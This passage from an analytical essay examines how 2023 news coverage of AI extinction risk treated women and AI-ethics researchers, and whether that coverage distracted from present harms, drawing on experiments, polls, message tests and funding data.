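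A separate list of women changes whom reporters call only if they use it. Kassova advised journalists covering the British election to consult a directory of women experts and, for every male politician they interviewed, to interview a woman from the same party or from civil society. She added that a less senior person with deep knowledge was often a good choice. That advice would probably do more for AI coverage than another ranking, because reporters keep returning to the same few men for their seniority.

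### Five articles about extinction

Andrea Horváthová's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), examined British newspaper articles about AI as a threat to human existence. The pronoun counts cover a wider range of stories, from chatbots to share prices. Horváthová searched a newspaper database for the six months after ChatGPT's release and got 423 results. After she removed the irrelevant ones, 196 articles from 33 newspapers remained, with a peak in May 2023. Most mentioned the threat only in passing.

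She sorted the articles by newspaper, length, politics, theme and how prominently they featured extinction, then picked five examples, stopping when further ones seemed to add nothing new.

| Newspaper | Kind of article | Treatment of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | Feature of about 2,000 words | Describes AI as a monstrous threat and suggests abandoning its development |
| The Independent | Short news report | Presents the extinction statement through its famous signatories |
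| The Guardian | Opinion piece by a novelist | Calls talk of extinction "silly" and a distraction |
| The Times | Opinion piece by two Oxford professors | Proposes six ways to contain AI and warns against over-regulation |
| The Herald, Scotland | Political analysis | Mentions an "existential threat", then turns to disinformation and Scottish industry |

Horváthová read each article using critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power. She looked first at the wording and metaphors, then at who had produced the article and whom it quoted, and finally at how it fitted into wider social and economic arrangements. She noted, for instance, the Daily Mail's claim that "we" had created AI, wording that spreads the responsibility from a few companies to everyone.

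She found that Musk, Altman and Hinton dominated. The articles typically quoted an influential person on the danger, with little explanation of how AI could kill everyone. They grouped professors and executives as "experts" and included few specialists from outside computer science, the industry and government. Only the Guardian asked what the speakers stood to gain. All five relied entirely on male sources from rich countries. One of the few women mentioned appeared as the victim of a misused photograph.

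This shows what the quotations were for, which a ratio does not. A reader who learns that Altman fears extinction, but not why, can only decide whether to trust Altman. If reporters had explained the argument, readers could have judged it regardless of who made it, and it would have mattered less that the speakers were all famous men.

Five articles can't show how common any of this was. Horváthová chose them for variety, so they don't represent the other 191 as a random sample would. Even a random sample of five could easily mislead. If seven in ten articles quoted no woman, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the five quoted one. Horváthová acknowledges that five articles can't capture the full range of coverage. Her conclusion still describes British news media as a whole as alarmist, even though one of the five articles rejects the alarm outright.

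She says openly that her politics are left-wing, that she opposes the focus on distant AI catastrophes, and that she took up the subject after noticing this focus in the news. A sceptic can still read an article accurately, but other readers might have stressed different things. She also makes mistakes about the people she is tracing. She names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded, and calls Altman a prominent effective altruist. These errors weaken her complaint that all five articles featured effective altruists without identifying them as such, but they don't affect her observation that the sources were men, which anyone can check.

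### Women and the ethics side

None of the five articles in Horváthová's sample quoted a woman, but two came from men who doubted the predictions of doom. In the Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche argued that misinformation and economic inequality were the real problems. The Times article came from John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt, professors who both belonged to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Her sample therefore included critical voices but no women, although she presents the absence of the two as closely connected.

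Kassova's Guardian article about the absence of women has the opposite mixture. She asked how to preserve the concerns of women such as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had just lost their seats on OpenAI's board, and linked them with people who thought Altman was moving too fast for humanity's safety. That worry is much closer to the extinction-risk side's than to Gebru's, and other newspapers would have called some of these women doomers.

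An editor could therefore correct one imbalance without correcting the other. Quoting Toner instead of Hinton would raise the share of women but wouldn't add to the coverage of present harms. An editor who replaced Altman with Narayanan would gain an expert on the faults of existing systems without changing the ratio of men to women. The complaint about Li concerned only gender, because it was that the Times had denied her credit for helping to build modern AI, and nobody suggested that it had suppressed her warnings.

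The women and the ethicists were often the same people. Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini and Margaret Mitchell were among the most prominent members of the ethics side, so a reporter who left them out quoted fewer women and fewer ethicists. In the Washington Post's article of May 2023, the first woman quoted was also the first named person to argue for concentrating on current risks. Kassova cites a 2022 survey in which American women were more worried than men about various uses of AI, by 8 to 16 points. But those uses included medical diagnosis and repetitive work, so the survey isn't evidence that women in general would side with the ethicists against the people who feared extinction.

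Reporters' dependence on powerful sources would explain much of both gaps. Horváthová cites a count of British AI coverage from the first eight months of 2018, in which 33% of the different sources came from industry, nearly twice the number from universities and six times the number from government. Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles. Executives are mostly men, and the leading figures on the ethics side didn't run AI companies, so a reporter who starts with executives will tend to miss women and ethicists. Among people who feared extinction, the same habit would favour only those who were famous or in charge of a company, like Hinton and Altman.

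Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge argue in *Freezing out* (2023), a study of Canadian news, that established news organisations helped to keep AI a "cold controversy", in which disagreements exist but rarely become a public argument. Newspapers in 2023 were full of people arguing about AI, but an argument over whether AI will save or destroy humanity can leave other disputes cold, such as whether a welfare office should use it at all. Bloomberg's newsletter about Altman and Yudkowsky is one example of this.

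None of these studies counted quotations by viewpoint, so it is still uncertain how badly the ethics side fared overall. The pronoun searches measured gender. Allaham and colleagues counted subjects, but an article about biased hiring software may quote only the company that sells it. To find out, someone would have to take a large random sample of articles from 2023 and record each speaker's gender, employer, main concern and share of space. Kassova's experts suggested using AI to monitor gender in the news. Software could probably help with viewpoint too, though people would have to check how it classified someone like Altman.

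TIME's cover for its 2025 Person of the Year, the "Architects of AI", included women but no one known mainly for warning about the harms AI was already doing. It recreated a famous photograph of builders having lunch on a steel beam above New York. According to DW, the eight people on the beam were Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Li. All eight led technology companies. Two were women, compared with none of the twelve in the New York Times.

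## What the coverage did to public opinion

Coverage can change how worried people are about a danger, what they think of those who warn about it, and how much time and money institutions spend on it. Any one of these can change without the others. A voter can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased software, but a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

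The distraction hypothesis is that attention to extinction reduces attention to the harms AI is already causing. Its proponents in 2023 mostly applied it to institutions, but the best experiments so far have tested it on members of the public.

### The argument from finite attention

In June 2023 Whittaker called the talk of extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. That month Raji also said a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October Buolamwini said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than present ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The bioethicist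 Jecker and several co-authors (2024) made an academic version of the argument, blaming the "headline-grabbing" nature of extinction risk.

Most people who said that attention to extinction risk drew attention away from other problems did not explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave an explanation in July 2023. It argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a popular subject tends to become more popular. If extinction becomes a global priority, something else must get less attention and money. The paper compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little funding because it is so unlikely. It added that rules written for one danger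 can make another harder to address. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but it could also make companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

Attention is finite, but the critics' argument is weak in assuming that attention to extinction displaces attention to bias rather than to something else. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year, two of them on biased software. If it replaces two hearings on cryptocurrency with two on extinction, the hearings on bias are unaffected, and members who became interested in AI because they feared extinction may attend them too. If it drops the hearings on bias instead, the critics are right.

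Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, argued that present and future harms from AI often have the same causes, which gave a reason to expect attention to spread from one to the other. Their example was software that a health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software estimated need from past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so it underestimated how ill they were, although nobody had designed it to discriminate. A far more powerful system that pursued the wrong goal could do far more damage, and independent audits might catch both kinds of mistake. Brauner and Chan admitted that work on the two kinds of harm sometimes differs.

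Technology executives, as well as the ethics side, complained of distraction. One of Richards's co-authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out immediate challenges. Their public arguments against fears of extinction fit poorly with the version of the hypothesis that Nature's editors had endorsed, in which technology companies promote those fears to escape regulation.

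The word "distraction" also implies that the shift in attention was bad. Two people could agree on where attention had gone but disagree about whether that was bad if one put the risk of extinction at 10% and the other put it near zero. Surveys and experiments can help only with the factual question of whether attention to one danger reduced attention to the other.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

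Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, writing down their hypotheses before collecting any data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

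A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in participants' answers would come from the subject rather than the writing.

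Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In February they rated AI's *capability*, or "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording mixed up several ideas, so in May they asked separately about *likelihood*, meaning whether the outcome would happen within ten years, and *impact*, meaning how significant it would be if it did. In June they asked about all three.

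The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of people who read nothing. The last column shows how often a difference at least that large would turn up by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want this figure below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses and could expect three or four to pass that threshold by luck alone, so they corrected the figures for the number of tests.

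| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
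| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made readers somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28 points, as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved their answer up by one point and the rest had not changed theirs.

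If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates showed a rise, although only the February rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. It deserves to be taken seriously because it is the largest effect on immediate harms in the table and is in the direction the critics predicted. But it did not reappear in June among a larger group of Americans. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in June was between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any distraction was probably small. The two experiments also measured impact differently. In May each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in June each participant rated every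 statement.

In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because few events could have a greater impact than human extinction. Perhaps some participants rated the impact of extinction lower because they thought it would never happen. If so, the question did not fully separate impact from likelihood, and the May result is harder to interpret.

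Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. This wording is more careful than the paper's title. It describes the results fairly and leaves open the possibility of distraction in conditions that the experiments did not create.

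### What five headlines can't show

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, whereas the coverage of 2023 went on for months. A small effect could grow with repetition, or it could fade as people got used to the subject. By February 2024, the people who read no headlines in the experiment had also lived through the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. If that coverage had already made everyone less interested in bias, the experiment would have found no difference between the groups.

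Asking about a harm also brings it to mind. Someone who has just read about killer machines and is then asked about biased software will think about biased software, at least while answering, but in ordinary life nobody asks. Richards's argument about finite attention concerns what people think and talk about when they have a choice, and a person can rate two problems as equally serious but only ever read about one of them. Rating scales don't make people choose between problems, so every rating can go up at once. A better test would give people an hour and a choice of articles, or a sum of money to divide between causes.

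The experiments also did not show participants any dispute between ethicists and doomers. Each group read headlines on a single theme, so the results are about extinction stories in general, not about coverage that framed the two camps as in conflict.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns legislators and funders. A participant in an online experiment can take both dangers seriously, but a foundation that spends $1 million on one project cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction stories affect the news agenda, research funding or regulators.

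*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that little research has examined how people change their minds when they hear the arguments at length. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after the event. People who go to a book talk have chosen the subject, so they may react differently from people who come across it in the news.

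### What people told pollsters

Journalists credited the coverage with changing public opinion before experiments had tested its effect. In June 2023, Meyer wrote in Fortune that the vast majority of Americans saw an existential threat from AI, "no doubt because a host of big names" kept telling them about one. Whether a vast majority saw such a threat depends on which question pollsters asked.

| Poll of Americans in 2023 | What it asked about | Result |
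|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | Whether AI threatens humanity or civilisation | 61% said yes |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | The extinction statement, word for word | 59% agreed |
| YouGov, August | Whether AI "could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
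| YouGov, 20 November | The same question as on 3 April | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the only question in the table on how people felt about extinction, but its wording is ambiguous. "How concerned, if at all," could refer to how likely extinction is or how terrible it would be. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very". In YouGov's follow-up question later that month, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

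The August question, which WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported, is much easier to agree with than April's. "Could someday" covers any possibility at any date, so even someone who never thinks about AI can say yes. This probably explains most of the difference between the two results, although the August poll also surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

Outlets described the same Reuters/Ipsos result differently. Reason reported that 61% of 4,415 adults thought AI could threaten the future of civilisation. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* said that 61% thought AI posed "risks to humanity", and noted that the poll didn't make clear what those risks were. A person worried about mass unemployment could have said yes to either version. Another 22% said no and 17% were unsure, so HotHardware also reported that 78% believed in the threat or would not rule it out.

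In June Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement, using its exact words. The statement asks for the risk of extinction to be made a priority but gives no probability, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want governments to work on it. 26% disagreed with the statement. When asked why, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks. Others thought that different threats were more urgent. The year's most famous extinction warning does not seem to have distracted this last group, who read it and named something else they cared about more.

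None of these polls shows that the "big names" changed anybody's mind, because none includes answers to the same question from before the coverage began. YouGov's April poll came five days after *Time* published Yudkowsky's article, so its 46% may already reflect the coverage. The extinction question was also the last of three, and nearly 70% of people in a YouGov poll that day supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. If the pause question came first, it could have made people anxious before they answered the one about extinction.

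Concern did not keep rising in YouGov's later polls. By 20 November, after Hinton's warning, the extinction statement and a summer of coverage, YouGov found that 43% were concerned. YouGov reported 39% in 2024, and MarketingProfs reported 36% from a YouGov survey at the end of that year. A fall of ten points is too large to be sampling error. People may have got used to the warnings, or started using chatbots and found them less frightening than they expected. Concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Knowledge may cause worry, or worried people may read more about the subject.

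Public opinion can also affect how far a warning spreads. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's resignation post, which had 100 million views, with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million. Coxon's post got 16 times as many views as Leike's with much the same message two years later, probably in part because the audience was readier to pass it on. So when a survey finds more worry after heavy coverage, the worry may have helped the coverage spread, rather than the coverage causing the worry.

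### Which warnings move people to act

In October 2025, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they surveyed 1,063 people using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary scale they can give every message a high score.

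Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The campaigners suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly technology can improve, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

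The test supports the view that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign, but it only compared the messages with one another. A message that ranked last of six could still persuade more people than no message at all. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about extinction, and one badly received line can lower the result for a whole theme, as a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality did for mental health.

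The result also gives little support to the ethics side, because the six themes did not include surveillance or racial bias. Inequality, the theme closest to the ethicists' usual subjects, was also among those that people tended to choose as least persuasive. The everyday harms that people found more persuasive than extinction were unemployment and danger to children, and neither was the central warning of Gebru or Buolamwini.

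The explanation that people respond to dangers that could affect them personally is less certain than the ranking. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 72% of respondents said they were not concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours, and people expected more harm to society than to their own lives. Messages about jobs may work because people worry about their children or their country as much as about themselves.

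All the authors worked for organisations that try to influence policy or opinion: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted messages that would mobilise people, so they had a stake in finding one that worked. They had less reason to want the extinction message to do badly, since they accept that extinction is a real danger and describe themselves as part of the AI safety community. They plan to campaign on jobs and children so that the public demands rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, since people who fear extinction hope that present harms will draw attention to their cause. An ethics researcher might support the rules and still resent having their concerns used this way.

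Trippenbach and his colleagues also doubt that the warnings of 2023 had much lasting effect. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. If prominent coverage automatically made people consider an issue important, three years of it should have moved AI higher.

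### What people thought of the researchers

No known study has measured whether coverage of a feud changed the public's trust in either side. Hoes and Gilardi asked about risks, the pollsters asked about AI, and the campaigners asked about messages, but none asked what people thought of "doomers" or "ethicists". Many people might not have recognised the terms.

The nearest evidence concerns "AI scientists" as a single group. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports national surveys in which American adults rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in late 2023. Respondents rated AI scientists as fairly competent (3.65) but gave them their lowest score (2.33) for avoiding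 unintended consequences.

Warnings from both sides could have contributed to that low mark, since biased software and runaway machines are both unintended consequences. But the surveys first covered AI scientists in February 2024, so they can't show whether trust in them was higher before the 2023 coverage. They also don't show whom respondents had in mind. Someone who distrusts "AI scientists" might be thinking of Altman, and might trust Gebru or Hinton because they had left a technology company.

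Walter and colleagues also asked which news sources people used. News sources and political ideology together explained only 6.7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 37.7% for scientists in general. So it made little difference whether a person watched Fox News or read a centrist newspaper. The coverage could still have had an effect, because a story that appears in every outlet could influence all their audiences equally.

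The same surveys provide some evidence about the ideological sorting that Bristow and colleagues feared. In 2025, liberals and conservatives were 1.32 points apart on climate scientists but only 0.28 points apart on AI scientists, and the gap had narrowed since the year before. YouGov's August 2023 poll had found almost no difference between the parties on the risk of extinction from AI. By early 2025, press coverage of the two camps had not made them a partisan issue for most Americans.

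The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could write two accurate reports of a hearing where a doomer and an ethicist testify, one about their clash and the other about the law they both want. They could give each report to a random group, give a third group no report, and ask everyone how much they trust the two witnesses. Readers of the first report might trust both witnesses less, or they might pick a side and trust only that witness, but nobody knows which.

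### Legislators and funders

In 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory, in policy, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants. Grunewald works in AI governance, admits to being closer to the extinction-risk side, and calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights since the summer. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.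 Grunewald gave the summit less weight than the executive order. It could equally deserve more, because senior ministers' time is the kind of limited resource that the hypothesis is about, while introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort.

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. For most topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. This slightly supports the critics, but Grunewald's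 summary doesn't mention it.

Reading these numbers as causes and effects means assuming that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald says is not accurate. The pause letter, for example, made people search for extinction, and Bender's reply to it made people search for Bender, so both searches would rise together even if nobody who read about extinction went on to look her up. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, since most people who search for it have no interest in AI.

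Still, the figure for Bender suggests that framing the debate as a conflict may have made the ethicists better known while misrepresenting what they thought, a possibility that critics of the press rarely consider. Reporters who wanted a quarrel had to call the ethicists to get the other side. Grunewald found that Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan all gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps around or soon after the extinction warnings of that spring.

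Funding for work on AI's present harms did not fall either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald notes that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so any loss of interest might have shown up later. The grants might also have been larger if the press had never covered extinction risk.

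Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and judged it largely unsupported. They examined four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. In each case they found either little sign of the effect or a simpler cause. ChatGPT, for example, could explain both the rush of investment and the new fear of extinction. They also pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

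Their paper adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because it relies on Grunewald for its evidence on searches and grants. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Making companies remove bias from their training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control, and a regulator's staff can't spend the same week on both.

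Whittaker also worried that the technology industry might have too much influence over attempts to regulate it, as she told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, in June 2023. Counts of bills and searches don't address this concern, because a government can keep bias on its agenda and still let companies decide what to do about it. Whittaker thought meaningful rules would come from pressure by the people most at risk of harm. That summer the executives of AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called "toothless".
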